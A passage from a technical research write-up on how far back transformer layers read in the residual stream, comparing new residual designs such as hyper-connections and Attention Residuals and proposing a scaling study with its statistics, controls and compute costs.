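| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 12 to 32 layers | Algorithm for the indirect-object task | Width, number of heads |
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2, 12 to 48 layers | Algorithm up to 24 layers, type of head in the last step beyond that | Width, number of heads |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 1B to 70B | Behaviour in all three sizes, algorithm only in the largest | Width, number of heads |
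| Da Silva and colleagues | 36 models, 1.5B to 70B | Behaviour after steering | Width, family, training data, fine-tuning |

The Pythia models would allow a better comparison, because their depth does not always increase with size. Pythia 1B has 16 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24, but both have a width of 2,048. Pythia 410M also has 24 layers but is half as wide. If connections are longer in the 1.4B model than in the 1B model, but about the same length in the 410M and 1.4B models, depth is a more likely cause than width. The 1B model also has fewer and larger attention heads than the 1.4B model, so comparing the two doesn't fully isolate depth.

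Researchers also need to know how much models differ when only the random seed changes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that, in Pythia 14M, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same point in training for every seed. A similar test could measure how much the lengths of connections vary between seeds. The main successor role in Pythia 160M moved from layer 5 to layer 11 within a single training run, so a six-layer difference between two models could easily be unrelated to their depth.

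## How new residual designs change what a layer can read

Nearly all the language models in these studies are pre-norm transformers, in which each layer reads a plain sum of everything written before it. Some developers have begun to replace that sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model from the Russian company Yandex whose layers learn how much weight to give to different parts of the model's earlier computation. The model has 48 layers, as many as GPT-2 XL, but even an exact measurement of GPT-2 XL's horizon might not apply to it.

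### The curse of depth

The new designs respond to a weakness of deep pre-norm models, whose later layers often contribute little. Researchers call this the *curse of depth*. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the Kimi team calls it *dilution*, because each layer's output makes up a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream grows.

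*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tested this on pre-norm models that had 12 to 32 layers but were otherwise identical. In deeper models, the residual stream's variance at the last layer was higher, and the layers were less useful and easier to swap. The proposed explanation is that a late layer's output is so small compared with the stream that the layer passes on its input almost unchanged. Because the width stayed the same, this is better evidence about depth than most comparisons between released models.

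The write norms in Llama 3.1 70B suggested that a late layer in a diluted model reads mostly information written many layers earlier, so dilution doesn't imply that layers read only a short way back.

### LayerNorm Scaling

The simplest remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, shrinks the input to later layers. In layer $n$, counting from 1, each sublayer $F$ updates the stream $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h + F\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)\Big)$$

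In layer 16, for example, both sublayers receive an input a quarter of the usual size. Their outputs are usually smaller too, so the residual stream grows more slowly. The small language model in *IMU-1* (2026) uses this method to balance the contributions of early and late layers.

It is doubtful whether LayerNorm Scaling achieves this. Suppose that each layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input and that all outputs are at right angles to each other. After 32 layers, the stream's norm is about 2.0, compared with 5.7 without scaling, but the norm of layer 32's output is 0.18 instead of 1. That output therefore falls from 18% of the stream's norm to 9%. Real layers can compensate by learning larger weights, so this is only a rough guide. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models with LayerNorm Scaling used their depth no better, and concluded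 that the method moves computation towards earlier layers. Srivastava and Kanan found that such models got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving only after 256.

LayerNorm Scaling changes how much each layer writes, but a layer still reads the plain sum. In the idealised example, layer 2 writes a vector four times as long as the one from layer 32. This should make old information easier to read and lengthen the horizon.

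### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections give a model several residual streams, typically four, which form the columns of a matrix $H$. From here on, $l$ counts sublayers instead of layers. Sublayer $l$ reads a weighted combination of the streams and adds its output $y_l$ to each stream with a separate weight:

$$y_l = F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(H_{l-1}r_l)), \qquad H_l = H_{l-1}A_l + y_l w_l^\top.$$

The vector $r_l$ contains the reading weights and $w_l$ the writing weights, while the matrix $A_l$ mixes the streams. The model learns all three and can adjust them for each token.

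Suppose a model has two streams and doesn't mix them. Sublayer 3 writes only to the second stream, sublayers 4 to 29 read and write only the first, and sublayer 30 reads only the second. Sublayer 30 then receives the output of sublayer 3 undiluted, with no relay in between. In general, the output of sublayer $i$ reaches sublayer $l$ with the coefficient

$$c_{i\to l} = w_i^\top A_{i+1}\cdots A_{l-1}\,r_l.$$

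In an ordinary pre-norm model, this coefficient is always 1.

Hyper-connections can make training unstable because repeated mixing may amplify the streams. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by making the mixing matrix approximately doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. The reading and writing weights can't be negative either.

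The constraint has a cost, because repeated mixing tends to average the streams. With two streams and the mixing matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

each step reduces the difference between the streams by a fifth. If a sublayer writes to only one stream, that stream contains 55% of the vector after ten steps and the other contains 45%. Later sublayers can then no longer use the choice of stream to pick out that vector.

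### Attention Residuals

Attention Residuals, the Kimi team's design, replace the running sum with a weighted average. The embedding $y_0$ and all earlier sublayer outputs remain available separately, and sublayer $l$ receives

$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} p_{l,i}\,y_i, \qquad p_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_l^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y_j)\big)}.$$

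Here $q_l$ is a learned query vector. Each sublayer has its own query, which is the same for every token. The weights still differ between tokens because the outputs $y_i$ differ.

For example, the attention sublayer of layer 2 can read the embedding and four earlier outputs. The scores and norms in this table are made up.

| Source | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Norm of source | Weight × norm |
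|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Layer 0 attention | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Layer 0 MLP | 2 | 7.39 | 0.59 | 2 | 1.18 |
| Layer 1 attention | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 20 | 1.60 |

The sublayer gives most of its weight to the MLP of layer 0. A much deeper layer could do the same, so an old output fades only if later layers learn to give it less weight. But the formula normalises the outputs only to calculate the scores and then averages them at their original size, so in this example the layer 1 MLP makes the largest contribution to the input despite having a weight of only 0.08.

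The full form of Attention Residuals requires the model to keep every earlier output in memory. The block form saves memory by grouping consecutive sublayers into blocks and adding up the outputs within each block. Each sublayer then reads a weighted mix of the embedding, the sums of completed blocks and the partial sum of its own block. Outputs in the same block share a single weight, so a layer cannot select one of them and ignore the others.

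The block size could also affect how the horizon scales with depth. The Kimi team's recipe uses about eight blocks, so each covers about an eighth of the model regardless of depth. AliceAI has twelve blocks of four layers each. If Yandex kept this block size in a deeper model, the distance over which a layer can select individual blocks would stay the same number of layers.

### What the learned weights show

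In a pre-norm model, every earlier output is added to the residual stream with the same coefficient, so researchers have to intervene in the model to find out which outputs a layer uses. In a model with Attention Residuals, they can start by looking at the weight the layer gives each output. If that weight is close to zero and the output's vector is not unusually long, the layer barely reads that output directly.

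Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, measured how widely the weights spread in 24-layer models with about 0.5 billion parameters. The measure is the effective number of sources,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_{l,i}\ln p_{l,i}\Big),$$

which is 1 if a sublayer reads a single source and $n$ if it gives equal weight to $n$ sources. At the final read-out, the effective number was 19.0 out of 49 sources in the full form and 3.6 out of 9 in the block form. The read-out therefore draws on many outputs, but these figures don't show how far back they are. A value of 19 could come from the last ten layers or from outputs all over the model.

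Hyper-connections show a clearer relationship with distance. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated the coefficients $c_{i\to l}$ in a trained model and found that they were largest between nearby sublayers but still substantial over long distances, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sharp cutoff.

*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports that the largest weight in Attention Residuals falls to about 0.2 in the deep layers of a 28-layer model, so those layers can't select much. But Luo and colleagues had to reimplement the method, and their version attends to the whole accumulated stream at each earlier depth. *Dual Attention Residuals* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method as attending to separate sublayer outputs, as in the formula above. When Luo and colleagues used separate outputs in their own design, the largest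 weight was about 0.6.

Weights on accumulated streams also have a different meaning. If $p_{l,i}$ is the weight on the stream after sublayer $i$, the coefficient of the individual output $y_j$ is

$$\sum_{i=j}^{l-1} p_{l,i}.$$

An older output is part of every later sum, so its coefficient can never be smaller than a newer output's. Even equal weights on all the sums would favour the oldest outputs.

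Even when each weight belongs to a single output, it shows only how much of that output is available to a sublayer, as a write norm does. It does not measure how much of the output the sublayer uses, or the output's causal effect. It also covers only direct reading, so it misses information relayed through the layers in between.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested how the average weight on sources relates to their causal importance by masking groups of sources in models with the block form. The two differed sharply, so researchers still need ablations to find out which sources matter, though they can use the weights to decide where to look first.

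Changing a source can also change the weights themselves. Su writes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to a source as

$$\nabla_{y_i}\mathcal{L} = p_i\,g + p_i\,\langle g,\,y_i - x\rangle\,\nabla_{y_i} z_i,$$

where $x$ is the weighted average, $g$ is the gradient with respect to $x$, and $z_i$ is the source's score. The first term is the effect of the source's content at its current weight. The second is the effect of shifting weight towards or away from that source. An ablation that lets the model recalculate its weights combines the two.

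### Trading width for depth in DepthBench

DepthBench compares ten residual designs under the same training conditions. They are ordinary pre-norm, the five designs above (LayerNorm Scaling, hyper-connections, mHC, and the two forms of Attention Residuals), three that rearrange the normalisation steps, and one that lets attention read stored information from earlier layers. In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the models at about 400 million parameters by making deeper models narrower, from 16 layers with a width of 1,216 to 32 layers with a width of 896. They trained each model on about 8 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate for each design.

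The last two columns of the table cover the last three quarters of the 32-layer models. A pair of layers counts as having a strong effect if skipping the earlier layer changes the later layer's output by more than 45% of its size, using the total effect measure from Csordás and colleagues. A pair counts as sensitive to order if swapping the two layers changes the loss by more than 15%.

| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Pairs with a strong effect | Pairs sensitive to order |
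|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Full Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |

In the pre-norm models, extra depth did not make up for the lost width. With full Attention Residuals or hyper-connections, models kept improving with depth, up to 70 layers. At 32 layers, the model with full Attention Residuals gave the correct next token about 7% more probability on average than the pre-norm model did. The differences are small but probably not due to chance, because Su found that the loss of models of similar size varied by only 0.001 to 0.002 between random seeds.

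Narrower models have smaller embeddings, which leaves more parameters for the layers. To check whether this explained the result, Wang and colleagues held the layers at about 300 million parameters in total. Models with Full Attention Residuals or hyper-connections still benefited from depth, even though the deeper models were smaller overall.

The effects between late layers are more relevant to the horizon. These effects are weak in the pre-norm models, as in Llama 3.1 70B, and stronger in the two new designs. Late layers in the new designs may read less from far back, or they may read more from everywhere. The scores measure total effects, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. Wang and colleagues also found that the learning rate can change such layer-level results, so differences between two released models may not come from their architecture.

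The two designs also use their layers differently from each other. With pre-norm or hyper-connections, removing a single layer after the first usually did little harm to accuracy on a set of easy science questions. With full Attention Residuals, accuracy depended on more of the layers, especially the first and last. Under the logit lens, pre-norm predictions approached the final answer steadily, while predictions with full Attention Residuals moved back and forth. The back-and-forth movement makes sense if each sublayer can read a different set of earlier outputs, but it would make logit-lens measures of effective depth hard to interpret.

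The results were less clear in larger models. Wang and colleagues compared 1.6-billion-parameter models with 28, 40 and 54 layers. Full Attention Residuals still improved with depth, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear benefit. The researchers suspect that hyper-connections need more careful tuning at this size, since all the models used the same learning rate.

### The versions in released models

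Full Attention Residuals used the most memory in DepthBench, and the instability of hyper-connections is a problem for large training runs. Released models therefore use the block form or mHC. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses mHC throughout its V4 series. Yandex chose the block form for AliceAI after it lowered the loss by about 0.017 in test models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The Kimi team's own Kimi K3 also uses the block form. Su describes its layout as 93 layers in eight blocks, so each sublayer chooses among at most nine sources.

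Su also examined the queries in Kimi K3's released weights. On average, a query effectively used about 600 of its 7,168 dimensions, and 45.5% of the entries were exactly zero once combined with the normalisation gains. The weight each source receives in this model therefore depends mostly on a small part of that source. An output could change considerably in other dimensions without much change in how strongly later layers read it.

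In DepthBench, Block Attention Residuals and mHC did not benefit from depth in the same way as the designs they come from. Block Attention Residuals had its lowest loss, 2.715, at 20 layers, compared with 2.730 at 32 layers. The best mHC model had 24 layers. Both variants were still competitive overall.

The learned weights suggest a reason for the block form's results. Until the first block was complete, sublayers gave almost no weight to the partial sum, so they read little besides the embedding. Layers in that block therefore cannot build on each other's output, so they cannot form anything like the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues report that this affects the first 8 layers of the 32-layer model. With their block size, however, the first block is complete after 4 layers, so they may mean 8 sublayers.

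Multiplying all the mixing matrices from the beginning to the end of a four-stream model gives a matrix whose effective rank can be at most 4. The rank was 2.53 to 2.81 for hyper-connections but only 1.44 to 1.65 for mHC, whose streams had become nearly parallel, as expected if repeated averaging removes the differences between streams. A model with mHC may therefore behave more like an ordinary pre-norm model over long distances than its four streams suggest.

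The weakness of the block form may depend on how long training lasts. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, roughly six times as many as DepthBench used. The block model had the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the loss) at 12.12, compared with 12.23 for mHC, 12.35 for the full form and 12.73 for pre-norm. The paper did not examine how far back the layers read.

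### Redefining truncation

Turner's definition of the horizon deletes old terms from a sum, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that has several streams or a weighted average. González-Martínez and colleagues describe all these designs as a memory that each sublayer reads from and writes to. This suggests a common definition, in which the test leaves the memory alone and changes only what each sublayer reads. For a horizon of $K$ sublayers, or $K/2$ layers, sublayer $l$ would receive

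$$x_l = c_{0\to l}\,y_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{l-K-1} c_{i\to l}\,\bar{y}_i + \sum_{i=l-K}^{l-1} c_{i\to l}\,y_i,$$

where $\bar{y}_i$ is the average output of sublayer $i$ and the embedding $y_0$ always stays visible. Only the coefficients depend on the design:

| Design | Coefficient $c_{i\to l}$ |
|---|---|
| Pre-norm, LayerNorm Scaling | 1 |
| Hyper-connections, mHC | $w_i^\top A_{i+1}\cdots A_{l-1}\,r_l$ |
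| Full Attention Residuals | $p_{l,i}$ |
| Block Attention Residuals | Weight of the block that contains $y_i$ |

With LayerNorm Scaling, each layer should also keep its original factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Deleting a whole stream in a model with hyper-connections would not test how far back a layer reads, because every stream can contain both old and new outputs.

The test should reuse the coefficients from the original run. Otherwise, replacing an old output could also change how the model mixes its streams or distributes its weights, and the test would no longer measure only the effect of removing old information. A second run could let the model recalculate the coefficients. If the loss were much lower than with fixed coefficients, the model would be able to compensate by reading from other places.

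Replacing old outputs with averages is particularly useful with Attention Residuals, because it keeps the sublayer's input closer to its usual direction and size than deleting them does. Suppose the test in the worked example deleted everything except the two outputs of layer 1. Their weights were only 0.03 and 0.08, but normalisation enlarges whatever is left, so the sublayer's input would be almost entirely the layer 1 MLP's output. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum, as *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* does, would not help, because normalisation cancels any common factor.

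In the block form, the test has to replace old outputs inside each block's sum. Masking whole blocks would be easier, but it would limit changes in the horizon to steps of four layers in AliceAI and about twelve in Kimi K3.

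## Designing a scaling study that would settle the question

No one appears to have published a measurement of the horizon across a family of models. Miller's truncation test comes closest, but he published a loss curve only for GPT-2 XL. A small team could now test a whole family, because suitable models are public and the test needs little computing power.

### Predictions to write down first

Suppose the horizon is 20 layers in a 48-layer model. The table shows the horizon to expect at other depths if it stays fixed, grows in proportion to depth, or grows with the square root of depth.

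| Layers | Fixed | Square root | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | None visible | 10 | 5 |
| 24 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 48 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 26 | 33 |

One equation covers all three cases:

$$k = a\,L^b.$$

Here $k$ is the horizon and $L$ is the number of layers. The horizon stays roughly fixed as $L$ grows if the exponent $b$ is near 0, and grows roughly in proportion to $L$ if $b$ is near 1.

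An exponent near 1 is not enough to establish a proportional horizon, however. The null curve for truncation gives the same exponent if distance has no effect at all. The study therefore needs the control that cuts the same number of connections at random, and should compare the horizon from the real test with the "horizon" from the control:

| Possibility | Exponent $b$ | Real horizon divided by the control's |
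|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | Near 0 | Falls as depth grows |
| Proportional horizon | Near 1 | Constant, well below 1 |
| Distance has no effect | Near 1 | About 1 |

There is some reason to expect an exponent near 1. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports that the average angle by which a middle layer turns the residual stream shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/L$ across the Pythia models. If old information becomes hard to read once the stream has turned by a certain total angle, the number of layers this takes should grow roughly in proportion to $L$.

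The first and last layers, however, turned the stream by similarly large angles in models of every depth. The horizon $k$ might therefore have a fixed part and a part that grows in proportion to depth $L$, as in $k = c + fL$. A power law fitted to such data would give an exponent between 0 and 1, so the team should fit both equations.

### Choosing the models

Three sets of models are useful for different reasons.

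| Models | Layers |
|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | 12, 24, 16, 24, 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 28, 28, 48, 64 |
| DepthBench, 200M | 12, 18, 24 |
| DepthBench, 300M | 14, 21, 28 |
| DepthBench, 400M | 16, 20, 24, 28, 32, 42, 70 |
| DepthBench, 500M | 17, 26, 34 |
| DepthBench, 300M excluding embeddings | 16, 24, 32, 42, 70, 84 |
| DepthBench, 1.6B | 28, 40, 54 |

Pythia's two 24-layer models allow a comparison at equal depth, but the family covers a narrow range of depths. If layers read back at most 20 layers regardless of model depth, only the 32-layer model would be deep enough to show that limit clearly.

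Qwen 2.5 represents current models and reaches 64 layers. The two smallest models have the same depth, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Qwen can show whether a result extends to current models, but it can't separate the effect of depth from that of size because the two deeper models are also larger.

DepthBench is the best set of models for isolating the effect of depth. Wang and colleagues trained every pre-norm model below 1 billion parameters on the same kind of data with the same learning rate. They released checkpoints in a wide range of shapes, but a team should confirm that the release includes the pre-norm models it needs.

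Equal parameter counts don't remove the effect of width. In the 400M series, the width falls from 1,216 to 640 as the depth rises from 16 to 70 layers. Suppose the horizon also depends on the width $m$:

$$k = a\,L^b\,m^c.$$

In this series, width is roughly proportional to $L^{-0.43}$, so a fit that ignores width would estimate $b - 0.43c$. With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the estimate would be 0.78. In Qwen and Pythia, deeper models tend to be wider, so the same fit would overestimate $b$.

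Comparing models of equal width solves this problem, and DepthBench contains three with a width of 896. They have 12, 21 and 32 layers, with the same number of attention heads and the same MLP size in each layer. Wang and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so training length also differs, at 4, 6 and 8 billion tokens respectively.

DepthBench also allows the reverse comparison, since it has 28-layer models with widths of 800, 960 and 2,048. The widest belongs to the 1.6B series, which uses a different form of attention and a lower learning rate, so comparing the other two better isolates the effect of width.

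Training length could also affect the results. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* compares the similarity of layers with a reference value for unrelated updates. In Pythia 1.4B, the gap to this reference fell from about 44% after 2 billion training tokens to 26% after 300 billion. In the larger OLMo 2 models, the gap stayed near 40%. The team could use Pythia's checkpoints to measure the horizon after 8 billion tokens, to match DepthBench, and again at the end of training.

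### The measurement

The basic test is truncation with the embedding and the read-out left intact. The following settings would make it comparable across depths:

1. Use 2,000 passages of 512 tokens, or about a million tokens, which is a hundred times as much text as in Miller's UFO-101 script. Calculate the average outputs from other passages.
2. Restrict only the last third of the layers and test horizons up to two thirds of the model's depth. In a 48-layer model, this means restricting layers 32 to 47 and testing about 20 horizons between 0 and 32.
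3. Replace old outputs with averages, with outputs from other passages, and with zeros. Run each version with original and with recomputed outputs.
4. At each horizon, run the random control with ten different sets of cuts.
5. Record the shortest horizon at which the extra loss stays below 0.05, and repeat the calculation with thresholds of 0.02 and 0.1. Also use a relative threshold, such as 5% of the extra loss at a horizon of 0.

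Pythia and DepthBench use the same tokenizer, so their losses per token are comparable. Qwen splits text differently, so the team should convert Qwen's losses to losses per byte before applying an absolute threshold.

For whole layers, subtracting running totals takes less compute than Miller's masks. If $S_j$ is the sum of everything layers 0 to $j-1$ have written, the last $k$ outputs add up to $S_j - S_{j-k}$. One subtraction per layer therefore replaces hundreds of masks, although the random control still needs the separate outputs.

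### How many depths the fit needs

Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, $\ln k = \ln a + b \ln L$. With $x = \ln L$ and $y = \ln k$, the slope and its standard error are

$$b = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}},$$

where $s$ is the typical distance of the points from the line.

Suppose a team tests only the three 1.6B models and finds horizons of 12, 15 and 21 layers at depths of 28, 40 and 54. (These numbers are made up.) The fit gives $b = 0.85$, and every point lies within 6% of the line. But with three points and two fitted parameters, the 95% confidence interval is $0.85 \pm 1.80$, which includes both $b = 0$ (a fixed horizon) and $b = 1$ (a horizon proportional to depth).

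Now suppose the team tests the seven 400M models and finds the following:

| Layers | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 42 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented horizon | 7 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 30 |

The fit is $k \approx 0.46\,L^{0.97}$, with a 95% interval of 0.78 to 1.17 for the exponent. The interval excludes a fixed horizon, although the points scatter more than in the first example.

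The next table shows the expected precision if measured horizons typically scatter by 15% around the line. An interval wider than ±0.5 can include both 0 and 1.

| Models | Number of models | 95% interval for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| DepthBench, 1.6B | 3 | ±4.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | ±0.91 |
| Pythia, 12 to 32 layers | 5 | ±0.62 |
| DepthBench, 400M | 7 | ±0.32 |
| DepthBench, all below 1B, width included in the fit | 20 | ±0.20 |

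Neither Pythia nor Qwen alone can reliably settle the question. Even the 400M series depends heavily on its 70-layer model, which accounts for half of $\sum (x-\bar{x})^2$. That model is unusually narrow, so the team should report the fit with and without it.

Exponents for depth can be hard to estimate precisely. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* estimated how loss depends on width, depth and training data, using about 200 data points. The exponent for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3, compared with 0.98 ± 0.08 for width.

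The precision in the table also assumes that every model shows a horizon within the tested range. If the horizon were fixed at 20, the 16-layer model would show none up to 10, the longest the test allows. Dropping that model would discard some of the best evidence for a fixed horizon, since a proportional one should appear there at about 7 layers. The fit should include the result as a lower bound. If $K$ is the longest horizon tested and $\sigma$ the scatter, the probability of seeing no horizon up to $K$ is

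$$P(k > K) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln a + b\ln L - \ln K}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Maximum-likelihood fitting can combine these probabilities with the measured horizons.

### Outcomes beyond average loss

An average loss increase of 0.05 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that loss rose by 5 on just 1% of tokens. The second case would suggest that a few predictions depend on connections the test has cut. The team should also report the share of tokens whose loss rises by more than 1, which means the probability of the correct token falls below about 37% of its original value. In a sample of a million tokens, even a 0.1% share would provide 1,000 examples.

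The study should also include tasks that might need long connections between layers. One candidate is the indirect-object task, in which late heads may copy a name that entered at the bottom of the model. Another is the copying task that Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to extract circuits from five Pythia models. The prompt contains a sequence of tokens such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to predict D. The sequence has no meaning that would help the model guess. These tasks are better candidates than ones that only involve distant words, which may not need long connections between layers because attention can connect distant words within one layer.

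The family stories in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* would show whether the horizon changes with the number of relationships to combine, in models that can do the task. On every task, the team should measure performance as a fraction of the intact model's and exclude models that score near chance when intact.

The copying circuit is also a good choice for tracking individual connections across sizes, which tests agreement between models at the most detailed level. For each connection, let $d$ be the number of layers it spans and $E$ its direct effect on the score of the correct token. The average length, weighted by importance, is

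$$\bar{d} = \frac{\sum |E|\,d}{\sum |E|}.$$

Two layers chosen at random are $(L+1)/3$ layers apart on average, which is 4.3 in a 12-layer model and 11 in a 32-layer model. Dividing $\bar{d}$ by this average corrects for deeper models having more possible long connections. All other components must keep their original outputs during the measurement.

The study should extract circuits more than once per model. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran three extractions for each model and type of input and got different sets of connections that did the same job. In models above 70M parameters, the connections shared across most types of input kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so the study should measure those.

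The team should also evaluate the circuit with only the selected connections intact. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. In the copying circuits, doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It would also keep long connections that the circuit is supposed to work without.

Tigges and colleagues found that the components of circuits fluctuated more during training in Pythia 70M and 160M than in larger models. Averaging the small models' connection lengths over several late checkpoints would reduce this noise.

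### Further controls

If every later layer depends on a single early layer, truncation can make the horizon appear to span the whole model. Restoring layer 0, then layer 1 and so on, would show whether this is happening. Another run should leave the first token position untouched, since its very large norm can distort the result.

The team should also test untrained models. Their loss has almost no room to rise, so the team should instead measure how much truncation changes the predicted probabilities, in both trained and untrained models. If the exponent is the same in both, it probably comes from the architecture rather than from training.

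The team could check the truncation result using pairwise maps of direct effects between layers, which do not require cutting many connections at once. Csordás and colleagues already provide the method, and the team could use it to fit the distance at which the average direct effect falls by half. If that distance scales with an exponent similar to the one from truncation, it is less likely that damage from the truncation test caused the result.

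### A decision rule

The team should choose the main version of the test in advance. Truncation with averages and original outputs is a good choice, because it measures what each layer needs from the current text without compounding errors. The conclusion would follow from the 95% interval for $b$ in the combined DepthBench fit:

- The horizon is proportional if the interval includes 1 and lies entirely above 0.5, and the real horizon is clearly shorter than the control's at every depth.
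- The horizon is fixed if the interval includes 0 and lies entirely below 0.5, and the ratio to the control falls with depth.
- The horizon grows more slowly than depth if the interval lies between 0 and 1 and excludes both.
- There is no evidence of a horizon if the real test and the control give about the same curve.

Pythia and Qwen can then be used to test how far the conclusion extends. They should have the same exponent, within their wider error margins, but may have different values of $a$. Results in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* cluster by family, so fitting a single line through all the models could make a difference between families look like an effect of depth.

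Several results would leave the question open. If DepthBench shows an exponent near 1 and Qwen shows one near 0, training or architecture matters more than depth. The horizon might also be fixed for average loss but proportional for copying, which would answer the question for each outcome but not give one rule for all circuits.

The exponent could also depend on the threshold. Suppose the extra loss at a horizon of $k$ layers is $E_0 e^{-k/5}$ in both a 24-layer and a 48-layer model, so the influence of old layers fades over the same number of layers in each. Suppose also that $E_0$, the extra loss at a horizon of 0, is 1 in the 24-layer model and 2 in the 48-layer model.

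| Threshold | Horizon, 24 layers | Horizon, 48 layers | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0 | 18.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.00 |
| 5% of $E_0$ | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0 |

The first two exponents are wrong because the deeper model's total possible drop was larger. A relative threshold fixes the problem here, but only because both curves have the same shape. If absolute and relative thresholds lead to different conclusions in the real data, the team should report the full curves and call the result undecided.

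### Cost

Testing six versions at 20 horizons takes 120 runs per model. The random control takes another 200 and the other controls about 80, so each model has to process a million tokens about 400 times.

Wang and colleagues report that their 400M models use 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations per sequence of 4,096 tokens. All 400 runs would therefore take about 3 to 4 hours on one A100 GPU, assuming the code reaches a tenth of the chip's peak speed. The deepest models would take longer because they use the hardware less efficiently.

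Under the same assumptions, the 23 DepthBench and 5 Pythia models would need about 130 GPU-hours in total, and the four Qwen models about 400. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $1,100. Circuit measurements and failed runs might double that cost. A team with less money could start with DepthBench and Pythia and add Qwen only if the result is clear.

Some training would also be feasible. Training new 12-layer and 21-layer models of width 896 on 8 billion tokens would remove the difference in training length from the equal-width series, and would take about 50 GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed. Repeating the whole 400M series with a second random seed would take about 300 GPU-hours and show whether differences between seeds are small enough for the fit to be meaningful.
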